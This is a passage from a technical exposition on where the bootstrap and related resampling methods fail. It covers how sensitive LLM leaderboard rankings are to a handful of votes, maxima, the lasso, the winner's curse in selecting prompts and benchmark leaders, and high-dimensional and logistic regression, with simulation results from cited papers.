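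People may also attribute a rating to the wrong model. Meta's first Llama 4 entry was a version customized to appeal to voters, and the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Removing 29 votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes could be removed from a public set of 57,477 to change the top of the leaderboard. Because trying every subset is impossible, they estimated how much each vote affected the rating gap between two models, removed the votes that shifted it most in one direction, and refitted the ratings to check the result. Removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of these votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower.

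This comparison ignored uncertainty, so the researchers repeated the test with ranks based on bootstrap intervals. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total, then moved another model into the tie for first place.

Each bootstrap sample randomly leaves out about 37% of the votes, here some 21,000, so the omitted votes for and against each model mostly cancel. The removal test drops fewer votes, but only ones that shift the ranking in the same direction. Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575, and the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials.

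A ranking can be stable under the bootstrap and still reverse when a small, chosen set of votes is removed. Suppose one model beats another by 5,150 votes to 4,850. If the models were equally good, the lead would have a standard deviation of 100 votes, so a lead of 300 is three standard errors, and only about one bootstrap sample in 700 reverses it. But removing 301 of the winner's votes, about 3% of the total, reverses it. Removing 3% of all votes at random would take about 155 from the winner and 146 from the loser, leaving the lead almost unchanged.

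With a million votes, a lead of three standard errors is 3,000 votes, so removing 0.3% of the total can reverse it. In general, removing about t/√n of n votes can reverse a lead of t standard errors. This share shrinks as votes accumulate, even when the votes are independent and the interval has exactly the right coverage.

A leaderboard's sensitivity to a few votes is therefore no evidence that its intervals are too narrow. Huang and colleagues found the same sensitivity in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games swapped the top two teams. The sensitivity does show that the order at the top depends on very few votes. An interval accounts for chance in who voted, but it is calculated on the assumption that all the votes are genuine draws from the population of interest. If a few dozen are careless, automated or dishonest, they can decide first place. Ranks make this worse because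 they jump whenever one interval's end passes another's.

Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader on MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges. They suggest that the experts and the questions made the ranking more robust. This may be right, but when the lead is the same number of standard errors, changing the leader in a smaller dataset requires removing a larger share of the votes. They also found that sensitivity depends on the gap between ratings.

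Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to adding and reversing votes, on five sets of chatbot comparisons and two of sports results. They also used a stricter criterion, which required a lower-ranked model to overtake the one above it by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average as a simple swap. On the set of 57,477 votes, removing 19 or reversing 12 was enough for the models ranked 22nd and 23rd.

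Adding votes was much less effective. Under the stricter criterion, adding chosen votes equal to 5% of the total did not change the order on five of the seven datasets. This is somewhat reassuring, because an outsider can add votes to a leaderboard but cannot delete them.

The operators can also remove thousands of votes at once by retiring a model and discarding its history. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and the 6.2% of the 57,477 votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Only about 1.5% of all pairs of models swapped order, so the overall ranking changed little. An ordinary bootstrap cannot measure this variation, because every refit uses votes on the same list of models.

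## The best of many scores, and the lasso: estimates that jump

Several other common estimates in machine learning have a jump or a kink, as Arena's ranks do. Examples are the largest value in a dataset, a coefficient that the lasso may set to zero, and the score of the best of several prompts. The bootstrap can be wrong for these estimates no matter how much data the analyst collects.

The bootstrap replaces the true population with the observed data, which always differ from it a little. For a smooth estimate such as a mean, this matters little, because the errors have almost the same distribution in two slightly different populations. Near a jump or a kink, a shift of one standard error in the true value can change that distribution greatly, and the data can't be used to estimate the true value much more precisely than that.

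### The largest value in a dataset

Bickel and Freedman's classic counterexample concerns n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown upper limit θ. The natural estimate of θ is the largest of them, M, which is always slightly too low. M falls more than x/n below θ only if all n numbers do, so

$$P\bigl(n(\theta-M)>x\bigr)=\left(1-\frac{x}{n\theta}\right)^n\;\longrightarrow\;e^{-x/\theta}.$$

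The true error, multiplied by n, therefore approaches a smooth exponential distribution with mean θ. The corresponding bootstrap error is n(M − M\*), where M\* is the largest value in a bootstrap sample. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) proves that this error is exactly zero whenever the sample contains M, which has probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63.2% in any large dataset. The true error is never exactly zero, so more data doesn't remove the mismatch. Another 23% of refits return the second-largest value, and 9% return the third-largest. Whatever the size of the dataset, the bootstrap distribution depends almost entirely on the few points nearest the limit.

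The percentile interval never contains θ, because no refit can exceed M. The basic interval extends above M, but not far enough. Bickel and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the smallest value estimates a lower limit. A bound that should have held 90% of the time held 75%, whether the sample had 50, 100 or 400 points.

The figure of 75% follows from the spacing of the points. The 90th percentile of the refits is always the third-smallest value, so the bound lies below the smallest value by the combined length of the first two gaps between points. Near the limit, all the gaps follow roughly the same exponential distribution, including the one between the limit and the smallest point. The bound fails if that gap is longer than the other two combined. It is longer than the first with probability 1/2. When it is, the excess has the same exponential distribution, so the excess is longer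 than the second gap with probability 1/2 again. The bound therefore fails a quarter of the time, for any n.

### Drawing fewer points

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws only m points for each refit, with m much smaller than n. With 10,000 points and m = 100, only 1% of the samples contain the original maximum. The typical refit falls about θ/100 below M, while M is only about θ/10,000 below θ, so M is an adequate substitute for the truth. Here is how often the 90% bound held in the simulations by Bickel and colleagues:

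| Points | Ordinary bootstrap | Larger m | m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 78% (m = 30) | 82% |
| 100 | 75% | 82% (m = 40) | 87% |
| 400 | 75% | 86% (m = 80) | – |

To convert the spread of refits on m points into an error bar for n points, the analyst has to know how fast the error shrinks with more data. The conversion factor is √(m/n) for a mean but m/n for a maximum, so using √(m/n) for a maximum with m = 100 and n = 10,000 would make the interval ten times too wide. Dalitz and Lögler (2024), in *moonboot*, tested a way to estimate this rate by comparing refits at several values of m. In their tests, the error shrinks as a power of 1/n. With 100 points, the average estimate of that power ranged, depending on the settings, from 0.68 to 1.11 for the maximum, where the true power is 1, and from 0.03 to 0.49 for a rank correlation, where it is 0.5. They recommend working out the rate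 some other way, for instance by simulating from a model.

The analyst must also choose m. The theory requires only that m grows with n while m/n shrinks to zero, which allows both √n and n^0.9. One published rule picks m from a range where the ends of the interval hardly move as m changes. In Dalitz and Lögler's simulations, this rule always chose m proportional to n, which violates the theory, and for one estimator its nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only about 70% of the time. A rule by Bickel and Sakov picks the m at which the distribution of the refits changes least when m is reduced by a quarter. Its coverage approached 95% as n grew, although the chosen m varied a lot between datasets.

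Dalitz and Lögler drew their points without replacement, which is called subsampling. Subsampling works for any estimate whose rescaled error converges to a fixed distribution as the sample grows, while drawing with replacement works only under extra conditions. Neither method is a good default. For an ordinary mean, subsampling matched the standard bootstrap only with about 2,000 points or more and a lucky choice of m.

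### Coefficients that can be exactly zero

The lasso is a form of linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Analysts use it to choose among many inputs because the penalty sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero.

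Suppose the lasso shrinks the least-squares coefficient toward zero by one standard error, and the true coefficient is zero. In 68% of datasets the least-squares coefficient is within one standard error of zero, so the lasso returns zero, the correct value. In another dataset the least-squares coefficient might be 1.8 standard errors, which the lasso reduces to 0.8. The residual bootstrap then generates new labels from a model whose coefficient is 0.8. About 54% of the refits return zero, an error of −0.8, whereas 68% of the errors in the true distribution are exactly zero. More data shrinks the standard error, but if the penalty shrinks at the same rate, the mismatch stays the same size in standard errors.

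According to *Distributional Consistency of Lasso by Perturbation Bootstrap* (2017), Chatterjee and Lahiri proved in 2010 that the residual bootstrap fails for the lasso when any true coefficient is zero, and published a repair in 2011. The repair sets lasso coefficients whose absolute value is below a cutoff to zero before generating the new labels. In the example, the 0.8 would become 0 and the refits would have the right distribution. The cutoff must shrink as data accumulate, but more slowly than the standard error.

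This works if the cutoff separates the zero coefficients from the others. If a true coefficient is small but not zero, the cutoff may remove it, and the bootstrap then describes the wrong model. Other repairs depend on a similar assumption. *Asymptotic Properties of Lasso+mLS and Lasso+Ridge in Sparse High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2013) uses the lasso only to choose the inputs, then refits their coefficients with a method that has no kink. The residual bootstrap is valid for this procedure if the chance of choosing the wrong inputs falls exponentially as data accumulate. A later proof by Chatterjee and Lahiri covers a modified lasso with more inputs than data points, but according to *Monte Carlo Simulation for Lasso-Type Problems by Estimator Augmentation* (2014), it requires every nonzero coefficient to stay above a fixed size.

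### Parameters at the edge of their range

Some parameters have a limited range. A variance between groups, for example, can't be negative, so software reports zero when the raw estimate is below zero. Andrews showed in 2000 that the bootstrap is inconsistent when a parameter's true value is at the edge of its range.

The failure also occurs when the true value is near the boundary. Suppose the true value is half a standard error above zero and the raw estimate has normal errors. If the estimate is 0.2 standard errors, no refit can be more than 0.2 below it, because negative values are cut off to zero. The basic interval reverses the distances, so it extends at most 0.2 above the estimate, to 0.4, and misses the truth. Its coverage is 57% instead of 95%. The percentile interval has the correct 95% coverage, because cutting off negative values moves its ends in the same way as it moves the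 true value. But the percentile interval never worked for the largest value in a dataset, so neither interval is safe for every estimate with a kink or a jump.

### The winner's curse

The maximum of several scores has a kink wherever two candidates tie. It is also biased upward, an effect known as the winner's curse. If an analyst tries ten prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, that score reflects both the prompt's quality and its luck on those questions.

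Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the bias in simulations with 500 questions, where every prompt had a true accuracy of about 59.6%. They compared a system that tried between 3 and 50 prompts with an equally good rival that tried 3.

| Prompts tried | Best score minus true accuracy (points) | How often the system beat its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48% |
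| 5 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94% |

For independent scores, the bias in the best score grows roughly as s√(2 ln K), where s is the standard error of one score and K is the number of candidates. It grows quickly over the first few candidates and slowly after that. Resampling the questions to get a bootstrap interval for the winning prompt doesn't correct this bias, because every resample comes from the same questions on which that prompt was lucky.

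Repeating the selection in every refit helps only partly. If two models are equally good, the gap between their scores is luck, but the bootstrap treats that gap as real. The winner therefore changes less often among the refits than it would among new sets of questions, and the bootstrap underestimates the bias.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct for this by drawing m of the N questions:

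1. Rank the models on each sample of m questions.
2. Subtract the sample winner's score on all N questions from its score on the sample.
3. Average these differences over the samples and multiply by √(m/N).
4. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

For two equally good models with normal errors, this removes a fraction 1/√(1 + m/N) of the bias on average. The ordinary bootstrap, with m = N, would remove 71%. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true accuracies of 50% and 50.5% on 500 questions. Drawing 268 questions removed 82% of the bias and drawing 41 removed 96%, close to the formula's 81% and 96%.

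A small m makes the correction too large when one model is clearly better. With true accuracies of 50% and 60%, the winner's curse is less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18 points with m = 268 questions and 0.82 with m = 41. The weaker model wins more often in small resamples, so the method corrects for luck that played no part in the original ranking. Xu and colleagues use m = N^0.9 by default. In their simulations, this gave an error within 8% of that from the best m unless all the models were exactly tied. With 100 tied models, the error was about 50% larger than with the best m.

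Xu and colleagues applied the correction to 14 benchmarks, and the leader's score fell by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The largest correction was for LiveBench's instruction-following tests, which have only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems, the two tied leaders' scores fell from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. They also used the samples to estimate each system's range of plausible ranks, and could not separate the top 13.

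To check the method, they picked each benchmark's leader using half the tasks and rescored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average bias across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method corrects only for the candidates in the table, so it misses a company's unpublished attempts, such as the private variants on Arena. Its theory also assumes independent tasks, and SWE-bench violates this because its tasks come from 12 repositories. However, resampling by repository changed the correction for the top position only from 1.12 to 1.16 points.

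More tasks reduce the bias too, but slowly. Halving it takes about four times as many.

### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

An analyst can get an unbiased score for the winner by choosing it on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other. However, the standard error is √2 times as large as that of a score on all the questions, and a choice based on half the data is more likely to be wrong. The second half must also supply real outcomes, not a model's predictions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines 55 management papers that estimate the benefit of a decision rule, such as who should get a treatment. All but two relied on a fitted model to predict what would have happened, and the paper shows that this can produce large false benefits even with split data and a well-specified model.

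Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, uses repeated splits to recover some of the lost precision. It starts after a search has produced a fixed shortlist of prompts, and it uses questions that the search did not see. Each of R random splits divides these questions into a scoring half and a held-out half. If prompt k scores S_k on the scoring half and T_k on the held-out half, the estimate from that split is

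$$\sum_k q_k T_k,\qquad q_k=\frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{S_l/\tau}}.$$

The final estimate averages over all the splits. The weights q_k favor prompts that did well on the scoring half, and the constant τ controls how strongly. Unlike a strict choice of the best prompt, the weights change smoothly with the scores, so a standard large-sample approximation applies.

Zhang and colleagues compute the interval with a multiplier bootstrap, which needs no refits. Each question affects the estimate directly when it is in a held-out half, and through the weights when it is in a scoring half. A formula adds these two effects for each question. The bootstrap then subtracts the average total from each question's total, multiplies the result by a separate draw from a standard normal distribution, and averages the products. Repeating this with new draws gives the distribution of the estimate's error.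 With 500 questions and ten prompts, 1,000 repetitions took 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 281 milliseconds for resampling questions and rerunning all the splits. The two methods' interval widths agreed to within 0.8%.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets per setting, with five splits each and τ = 0.1. Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals was between 93.9% and 95.9% for 100 to 2,000 questions and two to ten prompts. The average widths, in percentage points, were:

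| Questions | 2 prompts | 5 prompts | 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| 500 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Using five splits instead of one narrowed the intervals by 22%, and going to ten narrowed them by only another 4%.

Coverage with smooth weights stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. When each split instead picked the better of two prompts, coverage fell to 89.8% if one prompt was truly better by roughly 4 to 6 points. With a gap that size, the winner often differs between splits, and each change of winner affects the score. The formula assumes that a small change in the scores leaves the winner unchanged, so it misses this variation and underestimates the standard deviation by up to 15%.

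But smoothing changes the quantity being estimated. The smoothed estimate is the expected accuracy of a prompt picked at random according to the weights, while most people would deploy the best prompt. The intervals narrow as prompts are added because the estimate averages over more of them. In the experiments with real models, Zhang and colleagues set τ = 1, which makes the weights almost equal. Two prompts scoring 40% and 30%, for example, get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%.

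The headline comparison measures both methods against the accuracy of the weighted choice, which is SIREN's target. On the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, after a random search for prompts, the best prompt's score on the evaluation questions was on average 3.1 points above that accuracy, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.1 points of it. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, across maths and law questions, the average errors were 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the 3.1 points therefore came from the difference between the two targets, so the simulations are the better evidence of the winner's curse.

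## Regression with many parameters: resampling methods that err in opposite directions

The bootstrap can fail for least-squares regression when the model has many parameters, even though least squares has no jump or kink. For a linear model with 250 coefficients and 500 data points, the residual bootstrap gives 95% intervals that miss the true coefficient about 17% of the time, while the pairs bootstrap gives intervals about 1.7 times too wide. More data does not help if the number of parameters grows along with it.

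The classical proofs keep the number of parameters p fixed while the number of points n grows, so p/n shrinks to zero. In the proportional regime, p and n grow together and p/n stays near a constant κ, here between 0 and 1. A real dataset has one p and one n, so an analyst has to judge which theory describes it better. El Karoui and Purdom (2015), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, favor the proportional regime even for datasets of moderate size, because its formulas can be accurate when p is quite small.

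The test conditions are favorable to the bootstrap. The labels follow the linear model exactly, with independent noise of the same variance σ² at every point. A 95% interval for one coefficient, chosen in advance, only has to contain the true value 95% of the time.

If the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, the true variance of a fitted coefficient is σ²/(n − p − 1), or roughly

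$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\kappa)}.$$

With 500 points and 250 coefficients, this variance is twice the σ²/n that an analyst would get by ignoring the other coefficients, and a good bootstrap has to reproduce that factor of two.

### Residuals that are too small

Recall that a fitted model's residuals are smaller than the real errors. To see by how much, write X for the table of inputs, with one row per point. The vector of residuals is (I − H)ε, where ε is the vector of true errors and H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ is the hat matrix, which turns the labels into the model's predictions. The hat matrix projects onto a space of p dimensions, so the residuals keep only n − p of the n dimensions of the noise. Therefore

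$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i e_i^2=\sigma^2(n-p),$$

and the average squared residual is σ²(1 − p/n).

The residual bootstrap makes its new labels from these shrunken residuals. The variance of a least-squares coefficient is proportional to the noise variance, so the bootstrap standard error is √(1 − κ) times the correct one. A nominal 95% interval then extends 1.96√(1 − κ) true standard errors to each side. At κ = p/n = 0.3 that is 1.64 standard errors, and the interval misses the true coefficient 10% of the time. At κ = 0.5 it is 1.39, and the interval misses 17% of the time.

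El Karoui and Purdom simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 points for each setting and refit each dataset 1,000 times. With Gaussian inputs and noise, their least-squares intervals missed the true value 9.8% of the time at p/n = 0.3 and 18.8% at 0.5. Four further simulations at 0.5, with other noise or input distributions, gave slightly lower rates, between 15.5% and 17.7%. They also tried the Huber loss, which the Chinchilla fit used, and the sum of absolute errors. Overall, they describe error rates of 10 to 15% at p/n = 0.3 and about 20% at 0.5.

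### Too few distinct points

The pairs bootstrap has the opposite problem. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63.2% of the distinct points, and a repeated point adds no new constraint on the coefficients. With 500 points and 250 coefficients, the original fit has 250 more points than coefficients. A bootstrap sample has about 316 distinct points, only 66 more than the number of coefficients, so its fit is much less stable. In effect, resampling multiplies p/n, the ratio of coefficients to points, by e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Once p/n exceeds 0.632, a large bootstrap sample almost always has fewer distinct points than coefficients, so the refit has no unique solution.

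El Karoui and Purdom proved a formula for the size of the error. Let w be the number of times that a bootstrap sample includes a given point. For inputs that are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, p times the average bootstrap variance of a coefficient approaches

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa-\mathbb{E}\left[(1+cw)^{-2}\right]}-\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\right],\qquad \text{where } c \text{ solves } \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+cw}\right]=1-\kappa.$$

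The correct value is σ²κ/(1 − κ). The theorem covers only independent weights that are always positive, so it is only a guide to the ordinary bootstrap, whose weights are nearly Poisson with mean 1.

At κ = 0.5, solving the second equation numerically gives c ≈ 2.82, and the expectation in the first equation is 0.398. The bracket then equals 2.91 instead of 1, so the bootstrap variance is almost three times the correct value and the interval is 1.7 times as wide as it should be. The variance is 32% too large at κ = 0.3 and only about 3% too large at κ = 0.1.

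In the simulations, the median overestimate of the variance was 33% at p/n = 0.3 and 181% at 0.5. An interval this wide almost always contains the true value, but it also fails to detect real effects. The excess width grows when some points lie much further out than others in all their inputs at once. For one such design, the pairs bootstrap intervals were 16% wider than the correct ones at p/n = 0.1 and 3.6 times as wide at 0.5.

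### The jackknife's error

The jackknife leaves out a single point at a time, so it hardly changes p/n. It still overstates the variance, by a factor of 1/(1 − κ). Algebra gives the change in the fitted coefficients when point i is left out:

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(i)}=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X_i\,\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Here h_i is the leverage of point i, the i-th diagonal entry of the hat matrix. It measures how strongly the point pulls the fit towards its own label, and the leverages of all the points add up to p.

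The jackknife adds up the squares of these changes. The expected value of e_i² is σ²(1 − h_i), so dividing e_i² by (1 − h_i)² gives an expected value of σ²/(1 − h_i) instead of the correct σ². With Gaussian inputs, every leverage h_i is close to p/n, so the variance estimate is too large by a factor of about 1/(1 − p/n). El Karoui and Purdom proved this limit, and their simulated ratios of 1.12, 1.41 and 1.99 at p/n of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are close to the predicted 1.11, 1.43 and 2.

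The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval should miss if the refits are roughly normal with these variances, and how often it missed in the least-squares simulations.

| p/n | Residual, predicted | Residual, simulated | Pairs, predicted | Pairs, simulated | Jackknife, predicted | Jackknife, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 5.2% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 10.1% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
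| 0.5 | 16.6% | 18.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

These problems are mildest for least squares. When El Karoui and Purdom minimized absolute errors, the pairs bootstrap intervals missed only 1.3% of the time at p/n = 0.1, and the jackknife variance was five times the true variance. Even at p/n = 0.01 it was twice the true variance, as it is for the median, which least-absolute-error regression generalizes.

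### How small p/n has to be

Despite its errors in the proportional regime, the bootstrap can still work for models with many coefficients when n is much larger than p. Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, calculated how quickly each method's error shrinks as n/p grows. For ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, the relative error in the variance shrinks in proportion to p/n for the residual bootstrap and the jackknife, and to (p/n)² for the pairs bootstrap.

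For least squares with p/n = 0.1, or ten data points per coefficient, the formulas give a variance that is 10% too small for the residual bootstrap, 11% too large for the jackknife, and off by only 3% for the pairs bootstrap. The pairs bootstrap is the most accurate of the three when there are ten or more points per coefficient, but the least accurate when there are two.

Coverage can be good even for very large models when p grows more slowly than n. Lam and Liu (2023), in *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation*, proved this for smooth functions of an average. They used Lam's method, which needs very few refits, and showed that the intervals' coverage error vanishes if p/n shrinks to zero, even with a single refit.

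They also tried the method on a linear regression with 9,000 coefficients, where one refit took about four minutes. Its coverage was close to 95% with one refit, while the basic and percentile intervals reached only about 80% with ten. The shortfall comes from having so few refits. If the original error and the ten bootstrap errors behave like eleven draws from the same distribution, the original is the largest or smallest 2 times in 11, so an interval spanning the ten refits covers the truth 82% of the time.

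*High Dimensional Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximations in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) found the same for other regressions. With 10 to 40 coefficients and 50 to 500 points, the coverage of nominal 90% regions for all the coefficients together moved towards 90% as the number of points grew.

### Repairs and their assumptions

Ordinary least squares with equal noise variance doesn't require resampling. The textbook interval estimates σ² by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n, and it works for any p below n. The same idea fixes the residual bootstrap, where dividing each residual by √(1 − h_i) before resampling restores the right variance. In El Karoui and Purdom's simulations, this brought the error rate back to 5%.

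The repair does not carry over to other ways of fitting. For the Huber loss, a standard rescaling of the residuals did no better than using them unscaled. The reason is that the residuals have the wrong distribution as well as the wrong variance. Leave point i out, fit the model to the rest, and call the error in predicting that point ẽ_i. For Gaussian inputs and large n,

$$\tilde e_i\approx\varepsilon_i+\lVert\hat\beta-\beta\rVert Z_i,\qquad e_i+c\,\psi(e_i)\approx\tilde e_i,$$

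where Z_i is a standard normal number, ψ is the derivative of the loss, and c is a constant that does not shrink to zero when p/n stays fixed. The prediction error is thus the true error plus Gaussian noise from the error in all the other coefficients. The residual is a distorted version of that sum, and for most losses the distortion is not linear.

El Karoui and Purdom's best general fix is to resample the leave-one-out errors ẽ_i after scaling them to match the variance estimated by least squares. With Gaussian inputs and double-exponential noise, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the intervals for the absolute-error fit missed about 3% of the time at p/n = 0.5, instead of 18%. With more uneven inputs, they missed about 7% of the time. The distribution of the scaled errors still has the wrong shape, but this matters less as p/n approaches 1, where a coefficient's variance depends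 on the noise only through σ².

Correcting the pairs bootstrap requires more knowledge of the data. El Karoui and Purdom gave each point a weight of 1 − α plus α times a Poisson count, so that every point keeps some weight, and chose α to make the average variance correct. At p/n = 0.5 the right α is 0.92, and the intervals missed the true value 5.7% of the time. Using 0.95 instead makes the variance about 30% too large. The right α depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on p/n.

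The jackknife has the same difficulty. Multiplying its variance estimate by 1 − p/n works for Gaussian inputs, but it helped little when some points lay much further out than others. Those points have high leverage and also contribute most to the sum in the leave-one-out formula, so dividing by 1 − h_i inflates the largest terms most.

The true variance depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on p/n. Liang and Ma (2026), in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, calculated it for inputs that are Gaussian vectors multiplied by a random scale for each point. At p/n = 0.5, the variance of a coefficient is 2σ²/n if every point has the same scale, 5.3σ²/n if the scale follows a normal distribution, and 9.5σ²/n if it follows an exponential distribution.

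### Drawing points from a learned distribution

Liang and Ma propose drawing each bootstrap sample from a diffusion model instead of from the observed points. A diffusion model is the kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise, and they train theirs on the inputs and labels together. Each bootstrap sample has n new points, all distinct, so p/n stays the same.

They proved that the resulting variance is correct in the proportional regime for a class of well-behaved input distributions with Gaussian noise, provided that the network learns to remove noise accurately enough at every stage. It is not enough for the generated distribution to be close to the true one. Their counterexample is a distribution with one input that matches the true one, except that with probability 1/n² it squeezes the input almost to zero. As n grows, this distribution approaches the truth by the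 usual measures of distance. But with probability 1/n²ⁿ, a bootstrap sample consists entirely of squeezed points, and fitting a slope to them means dividing by nearly zero. If the squeezing is strong enough, this rare event alone makes the ratio of the bootstrap variance to the true variance grow without bound as n grows.

Training the diffusion model on the residuals alone does not help, because the model learns a distribution whose variance is already too small. Adding a little noise to ordinary resampled points does not help either, because slightly perturbed copies of a point carry almost the same information.

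Liang and Ma simulated ten combinations of input and noise distributions, with 500 points and p/n from 0.1 to 0.5. The new method's variance was close to correct when the inputs were independent of each other. When the points had very uneven scales, the method reduced but did not eliminate the pairs bootstrap's error at moderate and large p/n.

These simulations were easier than real problems in one respect, because every true coefficient was zero and the labels were pure noise. This does not affect ordinary least-squares bootstraps, whose errors do not depend on the coefficients, but it makes the task easier for a diffusion model, which would normally have to learn how the labels depend on the inputs. The theory does cover some models with real relationships between inputs and labels, as long as the sum of the coefficients' absolute values is limited.

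### Logistic regression

Unlike least squares, logistic regression gives coefficients that are too large on average when p/n is not small. Zhao and Candès (2022), in *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, simulated 4,000 points with 400 inputs, of which 50 had an effect. A typical nonzero coefficient came out 16% too large on average, even with ten points per coefficient.

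The inflation grows with p/n and with the signal strength, which is the standard deviation of xᵀβ, the weighted sum of inputs that determines the probability of a yes. Each standard bootstrap raises one of these two quantities. The pairs bootstrap raises the effective p/n from 0.1 to 0.16 by leaving out points. The parametric bootstrap keeps all the inputs but generates labels from fitted coefficients that are already too large, so its artificial data have a stronger signal than the real data. Both kinds of refit therefore inflate the coefficients further, by more than the original fit did.

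For one nonzero coefficient, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 71.1% of the time with the parametric bootstrap, 76.3% with the pairs bootstrap, and 87.3% with the usual large-sample formula. In least squares, the pairs intervals are too wide and cover the true value too often. Here they are also too wide, but they cover it too rarely because they are centered in the wrong place.

An analyst who checked only average coverage would miss the poor intervals for the nonzero coefficients, because 350 of the 400 coefficients are zero. Multiplying zero by 1.16 leaves it unchanged, and the two bootstraps covered a zero coefficient 93.4% and 95.1% of the time. Coverage over all 400 coefficients was 90.8% and 93.3%.

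Some refits have no solution. If a flat boundary separates all the yes points from all the no points, logistic regression can always improve its fit by making the coefficients larger, so they grow without limit. When the labels are coin flips, such a boundary almost always exists in a large dataset of n points once p exceeds n/2. A bootstrap sample has only 63.2% as many distinct points, so the pairs refits break down once p/n exceeds 0.32, even though the original fit exists up to 0.5. Both limits are lower when there is a real signal. The parametric bootstrap can also fail this way, because it strengthens the signal and so lowers the limit.

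Zhao and Candès repair the parametric bootstrap by shrinking the fitted coefficients before generating any labels:

1. Estimate how widely the fitted sum xᵀβ̂ would vary over new points, using a quick approximation to leaving out each point in turn.
2. Multiply the fitted coefficients by a series of factors between 0 and 1. For each factor, generate labels, refit, and estimate the same quantity for the refit.
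3. Choose the factor at which the artificial data match the real data.
4. Run the parametric bootstrap from the shrunken coefficients. Because the true coefficients of this artificial population are known, the refits show how much the fitting procedure inflates coefficients and how much it scatters them.
5. Divide the original estimate by the inflation factor, and divide the ends of its interval by the same factor.

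In one example, the matching step estimated a signal strength of 1.96, when the true value was 2. The resized bootstrap estimated the inflation as 1.159 (true value 1.160) and the standard deviation of one nonzero coefficient as 1.327 (true value 1.337). With a hundred refits, its 95% intervals covered the truth 94.2% of the time, compared with 93.5% for formulas from high-dimensional theory. The formulas did slightly worse because they assume Gaussian inputs, and these inputs had heavier tails. The gap was wider with 400 points, 40 coefficients and very skewed inputs, where coverage was 95.7% for the resized bootstrap and 88.7% for the theory.

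The method assumes that one inflation factor suits every coefficient. Zhao and Candès expected it to be less accurate for coefficients that dominate the signal, but in a test with ten such coefficients it estimated their standard deviation to within about 2%.

They also tried it on a Korean health survey. They treated the fit to all 22,000 or so people as the truth and ran the method on 25 separate subsamples of 180 people, with 18 coefficients. Average coverage over the coefficients was 95.0%, against 92.2% for the usual formula. For blood pressure, the one coefficient they report separately, coverage was 91.3% against 87.5%, a difference too small to mean much with 25 subsamples. Both methods underestimated the standard deviations.

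You can't tell from p/n alone whether any of this is needed. In a Poisson regression, which models counts, with the same 4,000 points and 400 inputs, the fitted coefficients were almost unbiased and intervals from the usual formula covered the true values about 95% of the time.

Matching the few quantities that control the variance also works for other estimators. *Optimal Nuisance Function Tuning for Estimating a Doubly Robust Functional* (2025) studies an estimator that combines two ridge regressions in the proportional regime. The estimator's limiting variance depends on seven quantities, so the parametric bootstrap generates data from coefficients constructed to match them instead of the fitted ones.

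### More parameters than data

When p exceeds n, least squares has infinitely many perfect fits, so the analyst needs a penalty to choose between them. Ridge regression adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the least-squares loss. This penalty is smooth, unlike the lasso's, but it still interacts with resampling.

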